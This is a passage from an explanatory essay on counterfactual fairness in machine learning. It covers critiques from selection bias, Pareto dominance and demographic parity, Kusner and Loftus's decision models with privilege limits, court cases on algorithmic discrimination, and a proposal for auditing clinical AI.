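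Even a sound model of the whole population can fail on the people in a particular dataset. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that the usual models make an assumption normally made in randomized trials. If the errors are independent and nothing causes the protected attribute, then had the men who applied to law school been born female, they would look just like the women who applied. But in the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female.

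Selection can break the assumption that talent is independent of sex, even if it holds at birth. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of men and half of women are talented, that talent raises a person's grade from 3.0 to 3.6, and that sex has no effect on grades. Among men, 40% of the talented and 20% of the rest apply to law school. Women face more obstacles, so only 20% of the talented and 2% of the rest apply. About 67% of male applicants and 91% of female applicants are then talented, so the men's average grade is 3.40 and the women's is 3.55.

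A model fitted to the applicants will treat the 0.15 gap as an effect of being female and subtract it from women's grades. This penalizes the women who got past the obstacles, because a grade of 3.6 counts as 0.20 above expectation for a talented man but only 0.05 above for a talented woman.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model with independent errors can recover the true counterfactuals only if selection meets a strict balance condition. Roughly, for everyone of a given sex, changing their sex must multiply their chance of entering the data by the same factor, whatever their grades. They restrict the proof to birth sex, which is close to random in the general population, and consider the assumption even less plausible for race.

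They also describe an applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. The applicant would be exceptional without the disability, but the usual model would treat them as average. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognize such a person. Suppose two applicants have the same score and only one has the disability. If disability never raises a score, the disabled applicant's score without it would be at least as high as the other's. A predictor that gives positive weight to a person's possible scores both with and without the disability will therefore rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

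The reply works if the modeler has the right counterfactual scores. The objection is that the standard method will not produce those scores from data affected by selection bias. Silva largely accepts this, calling selection bias "extremely important" and recommending the paper.

### Can a fair rule leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, assume that the causal model is correct and ask what happens if a college follows it. They simulate 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only their race and test score. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities. Everyone with a say in admissions wants more graduates and is neutral or positive about diversity.

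Under counterfactual fairness, the college has to admit every applicant with the same probability, so admission becomes a lottery. Another policy with the same number of places would produce more graduates and admit more students from the disadvantaged group. Economists call the lottery strongly Pareto dominated, because everyone in this range of views prefers the alternative.

Some combination of race and score has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores the same applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it equals the maximum. So if every score was possible, everyone in the other group has the maximum chance too, and by the same reasoning, so does everyone in the first group. Admission is then a lottery in which all applicants have the same chance.

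The theorem holds only if the set of possible records is finite and there is enough randomness that a change of race could lead to any score. It fails if race shifts every score by a fixed amount, because the college can then set two cutoffs that differ by that amount. The red-car equation and the law-school model with additive errors both assume a fixed shift, so they avoid the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be the exception in practice, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways.

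According to a broader theorem, counterfactually fair policies are dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. The theorem assumes that the decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, and that the benefits of admitting applicants vary smoothly, without large clusters at one value.

Silva answers this kind of criticism by separating predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness restricts a prediction about one person, and a college can then consider other goals, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it allocates places. This separation is reasonable, although Silva admits that the original paper's abstract used the two words interchangeably. A college that simply admitted the applicants with the best fair predictions would still face the problem.

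### Is it only demographic parity?

In 2023, Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, a simple statistical rule. If they were right, causal modeling would be wasted effort, because it would lead to the same predictors as that rule. Silva wrote the 2024 note to rebut their claim.

Part of the claim holds when a predictor uses only background factors that are independent of the protected attribute. Its predictions then have the same distribution in every group, as parity requires. Parity can fail if the predictor uses other permitted inputs, such as a factor that influences the protected attribute. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also notes that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fairness between groups.

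Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, even in a simple case. Suppose each person has two potential scores, one for each group, and each score follows a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. Let a predictor measure how many standard deviations a person's actual score is above their own group's average. Its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity.

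If someone in group 0 has a prediction of 2, the prediction they would have received in group 1 depends on ρ, the correlation between the two potential scores. If ρ is 1, that prediction is also 2 and the predictor is fair. If ρ is 0.5, its expected value is 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. If ρ is −1, it is −2. We can never observe both scores for the same person, so no data or experiment can determine ρ.

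Parity gives counterfactual fairness here only if the modeler assumes that ρ is 1, which is a strong causal assumption. The critics have a practical point, because the simple additive models that researchers often use include that assumption. In those models, what counterfactual fairness adds to parity comes from an equation that nobody can check.

### Loftus's case for pragmatism

In 2018, Loftus and colleagues wrote that informed decisions about unfairness require "accurately modelling" the mechanisms behind it, and the Nature comment referred to true causes. In *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, Loftus (2024) instead treats a model as a tool to be judged by whether it is useful for a certain purpose. For example, engineers can use classical mechanics to control a driverless car even though physicists know the theory is wrong.

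Loftus thinks reviewers hold causal models to a higher standard than predictive ones, which escape criticism because they assume less. Yet people draw causal conclusions from predictive models too. One review Loftus cites found unjustified causal language in the titles or abstracts of 31% of observational studies in four leading obesity and nutrition journals. Another review, of four top medical journals, found that 56% of observational studies recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a randomized trial to confirm the result. Researchers who leave their causal assumptions unstated pass responsibility for them to readers, who know less about the study's limits.

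Causal models also give critics more to test. If *X* causes *Y* in a model, but an experiment that changes *X* has no effect on *Y*, the model is wrong. The same experiment does not refute a model that only predicts *Y* from *X*, and researchers may keep using that model for a purpose it cannot serve.

Loftus asks critics to check whether an objection to a causal model applies equally to a predictive one. Doubts about how a dataset measures race apply to both, while doubts about whether anyone can manipulate race, which Loftus accepts as reasonable, apply only to causal models. Assumptions that no experiment can test call for caution, and researchers who later build on them should keep repeating that caution.

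Causal models are easier to defend as useful approximations than as revealing the truth, but this defense suits some uses more than others. A partly wrong graph can still help people find where they disagree about admissions or policing. Using one to adjust an applicant's predicted grade is riskier because nobody knows how far a guess about ρ is from the truth, whereas engineers know roughly how large the errors of classical mechanics are at the speed of a car.

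## From fair predictions to decisions and regulation

Even if a fair prediction gets both Ann and Beth into the care program, Beth will gain less from it if she cannot get to as many of the extra appointments as Ann can.

In *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019) define an impact as an event that depends partly on a decision someone controls and partly on outside factors, which may be biased. A law school decides whom to admit, for example, but a graduate's salary five years later also depends on employers. The paper cites 2018 work by Liu and colleagues in which predictors that met fairness criteria could have worse effects than an ordinary predictor. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often harm marginalized groups.

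### Choosing who gets help

The 2019 method gives the decision its own variable. For each person *i*, *zᵢ* is 1 if that person receives a benefit and 0 if not, and *z* is the full list of decisions. *Yᵢ*(*a*, *z*) is how well person *i* would do with protected attribute *a* under those decisions. It depends on the whole list because helping one person can affect others, which statisticians call interference. The decision maker chooses *z* to

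maximize Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ]

where E means the expected value, Σᵢ adds up everyone's results, and *aᵢ* and *xᵢ* are the person's actual attribute and other features. There is a budget of *b* benefits,

Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ b

and a limit on privilege, for every person *i* and every other value *a′* of the attribute:

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] ≤ τ

Under the last condition, nobody can expect to end up more than τ better off than they would have been with a different attribute. The limit doesn't apply to people who do worse because of their attribute. If it did, it could rule out a plan that helps them but doesn't close the whole gap.

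Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper. A housing program can afford to subsidize one applicant's move to a neighborhood with better transport. Over ten years, moving would raise a majority applicant's income by $150,000 but a minority applicant's by only $100,000, because society discriminates against the minority. A program that maximizes total income will pick the majority applicant. $50,000 of that applicant's gain comes from privilege, so any limit on such gains below $50,000 rules out this choice. The subsidy then goes to the minority applicant, and total income is $50,000 lower.

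The 2019 version adds interference, meaning that what happens to one person can affect another. When one of two equally qualified neighbors moves away, others follow and property prices fall, which hurts the neighbor who stays. The table shows the two neighbors' annual incomes five years later.

| Who gets the subsidy | Majority neighbor | Minority neighbor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority neighbor | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
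| Minority neighbor | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |

The totals are equal, so a program that uses only the total could choose either. Kusner and colleagues treat each neighbor's income as an estimate of what the other would have earned with a different race. By that comparison, the first choice gives the majority neighbor a privilege of $90,000. They write that the second choice satisfies a limit of zero, but they check only the minority neighbor, although the formula applies to everyone. The majority neighbor still has a privilege of $10,000, so the limit would have to be at least that much.

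Some benefits can't narrow a gap. If a subsidy raises every recipient's income by the same amount, whatever their race, each person's privilege stays the same no matter who receives it. Kusner and colleagues say the remedy is then to design a better intervention, which an algorithm cannot do.

### Calculus teachers in New York

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on data from 345 public high schools in New York City. They imagined that the US Department of Education would pay for calculus teachers at 25 schools to raise the share of students who take a college entrance exam. In their model, this share depends on a school's racial makeup, its counselors, and the advanced courses available there or nearby. Nearby courses matter because students can often take classes at neighboring schools. The model includes effects from the five nearest schools and gives closer ones more weight. To measure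 privilege, the researchers compared each school's expected result with the results expected if its students were all Black, all Hispanic or all White.

Without a limit on privilege, 23 of the 25 teachers went to majority-White schools. With the limit, τ, set to 0.034 (presumably 3.4 percentage points), the teachers went to majority-Hispanic and majority-Black schools instead. As the researchers relaxed the limit, majority-Hispanic schools gained teachers at first and then lost them to majority-White schools. A computer solved the problem in less than five minutes in every setting, although problems of this kind can take exponentially long in the worst case.

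The researchers estimated the effects of calculus courses from existing records, not by having schools hire teachers. Schools that offer calculus probably differ from the rest in other ways that affect how many students take the exam, such as parents' income. The model's estimates of which schools would gain most may therefore be wrong. If so, even the plan without a limit might not maximize the number of students taking the exam.

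The limit on privilege also requires a counterfactual about race, with the difficulties that involves. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) avoid such counterfactuals by trying to shrink a measured gap between groups. They imagine a hiring committee that gets too few applications from one gender, believes that men and women are equally interested, and has to decide which career fairs to attend. The committee needs to know how a booth at each fair would affect applications from women and from men, but not what any woman would have done as a man. Gender only sorts people into groups, so someone who doubts that gender or race can be a cause can still use the method. However, the method assumes that the gap is unfair, which is the point in dispute in a case like Berkeley admissions.

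### What Kusner and Loftus asked for

At the end of the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues propose that fairness be "regulated by explicitly modeling the causal structure of the world". They then discuss tools for practitioners, so they may not have meant government regulation. Loftus and Kusner open the Nature comment by promising to outline what it takes to build models that expose the ethical issues beneath seemingly objective analyses.

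In the February 2020 lecture, Loftus says more specifically that designers should model the use of a prediction separately from the prediction itself, including how that use changes the world, and that they may need several objectives to represent different people's interests. Loftus would also like other researchers to do more interdisciplinary work, study ethics empirically, and ask whether the field's political economy is taking it in a good direction. Loftus expects people to disagree about which causal pathways are fair, and thinks the way forward is to understand the causes of unfairness well enough to reach a consensus.

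In *Doing Ethical Data Science*, an article for the London School of Economics, Loftus wants methods that make the human judgment in an analysis transparent and open to scrutiny, and does not try to minimize that judgment. Loftus also hopes that an understanding of causes and effects will inform regulation, but expects this to take time. By 2024, Loftus was writing that the progress of causal methods had "been stalled" by scientists who insist on correct models and computer scientists who prefer to assume as little as possible.

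### Causes in court

Judges already reason about causes, usually without a formal model. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) connects counterfactuals to the "but-for" test, which asks whether a harm would have happened without its alleged cause. In a dispute over credit scoring, a court could ask whether the same applicants would have been approved if the system had ignored where they lived. This is much easier to answer than a question about changing applicants' race, because it involves changing only the lender's rule.

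A court in Bologna, Italy, reasoned similarly in December 2020, when it ruled that a food-delivery company's ranking algorithm was discriminatory. Piccininni (2022) analyzes the ruling in *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm*. Top-ranked riders could start booking shifts at 11:00 on Mondays, and the lowest-ranked at 17:00. One rider testified that the top group could book up to 40 hours and the bottom group only one or two. Riders lost points if they did not log in at the agreed place within 15 minutes of the start of a shift, even if they were on strike or sick.

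The company replied that its algorithm was blind to the reasons for an absence. The judge rejected this defense because a rider who strikes cannot also turn up for work. Piccininni draws the reasoning as a graph:

strike → absence → lower score

The judge compared a rider's rank with and without the strike, letting attendance change too, as counterfactual fairness requires. The company never disclosed how its algorithm worked, but witnesses and documents were enough to establish that striking affected attendance and that attendance affected rank. The case was easier than most cases about race because a person can choose whether to strike.

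Other plaintiffs need evidence from inside the system. In a 2016 Wisconsin case about the use of a COMPAS score in sentencing, the court relied, by Binkyte and colleagues' account, on general expert opinion about how well the tool performed. Such evidence is little help in judging whether bias affected one defendant's score. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let victims request evidence from companies. But Binkyte and colleagues point out that it covered only evidence about compliance with the technical standards of the EU's AI Act, such as human oversight, not the code that a causal analysis might need. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

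US employment law prohibits some practices that harm one group disproportionately, even if the employer did not intend it. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), courts generally decide such cases in three steps. First the worker shows that a practice has this effect, then the employer shows that it serves a business goal. The worker can still win by proving that another practice would achieve the same goal with less harm. As *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the worker must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Identifying that practice requires a causal claim, but a much narrower one than the comment's "true causes of discrimination", because the worker does not have to explain why the groups differed to begin with.

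The third step could matter a lot for algorithms, because developers can often build many models that perform about equally well but affect groups differently. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative therefore exists in nearly all cases, and that companies should have to make reasonable efforts to find it. A company can search for one by comparing the results of its candidate models, without a causal model of society.

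Causal methods may create legal risk in the United States. Some counterfactually fair predictors need race as an input, as the red-car formula does, and Loftus complains in the lecture that fairness through unawareness is "encoded in US law". In 2019 the US housing department proposed protection from some discrimination claims for housing algorithms that used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them, but it dropped the language about algorithms from the final rule. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) considers an algorithm that deliberately favors a disadvantaged group. Such an algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States, after recent rulings against affirmative action in university admissions, but could be easier to justify in the EU. A court might see the red-car formula differently, because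 the formula uses race to remove an error, not to favor anyone.

### A proposal for clinical AI

In medicine, a causal approach to governance is so far a detailed proposal. In *Context is all you need* (November 2026), Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge a difference in an AI system's recommendations by its origin. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients because of an inherited gene, so race may be a reason to consider testing a patient with certain chest symptoms. Black patients also receive less pain relief because some clinicians hold false beliefs about them. An audit that only measures sensitivity to race would flag both the difference in testing and the difference in pain relief.

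Gorenshtein and colleagues want an answer on record to six questions before a patient characteristic can influence a recommendation:

1. Can anyone name a mechanism, such as inheritance or exposure, that links it to the outcome?
2. Would the link remain if discriminatory care and unsupported assumptions disappeared but the legitimate mechanism did not?
3. Is a more direct measurement available?
4. If the mechanism works through something about the individual patient, such as a symptom, has anyone checked for it?
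5. Does a current guideline or a citable estimate support the difference?
6. Does using the characteristic expand care or restrict it, and what would a mistake cost in each direction?

The second question resembles counterfactual fairness, but it concerns a hypothetical change in how society treats a group rather than in the patient's race. The third would rule out using health-care cost as a proxy for need when a better measure was available. A panel of clinicians, epidemiologists and experts in causal inference would handle the first three questions, and patients would give input on the fourth and sixth.

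Hospitals would then test a system with pairs of cases that differ in one characteristic. They would report how often its recommendation stays the same when it should, and how often it changes when it should. A system that ignored race would do well on the first measure and could fail the second. Regular audits would continue after deployment, and some organization would have the power to retire a rule.

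The paper includes no experiments and calls its claims "propositions, not findings". The second question is also about a world that nobody can observe, so panels may disagree about it just as modelers disagree about causal graphs. But the panel would have to record its dissent alongside the rule, where outsiders could examine it, much as Loftus wants. Doctors have already removed race adjustments from kidney- and lung-function equations, and Gorenshtein and colleagues note that this took a causal argument rather than a fairness metric.
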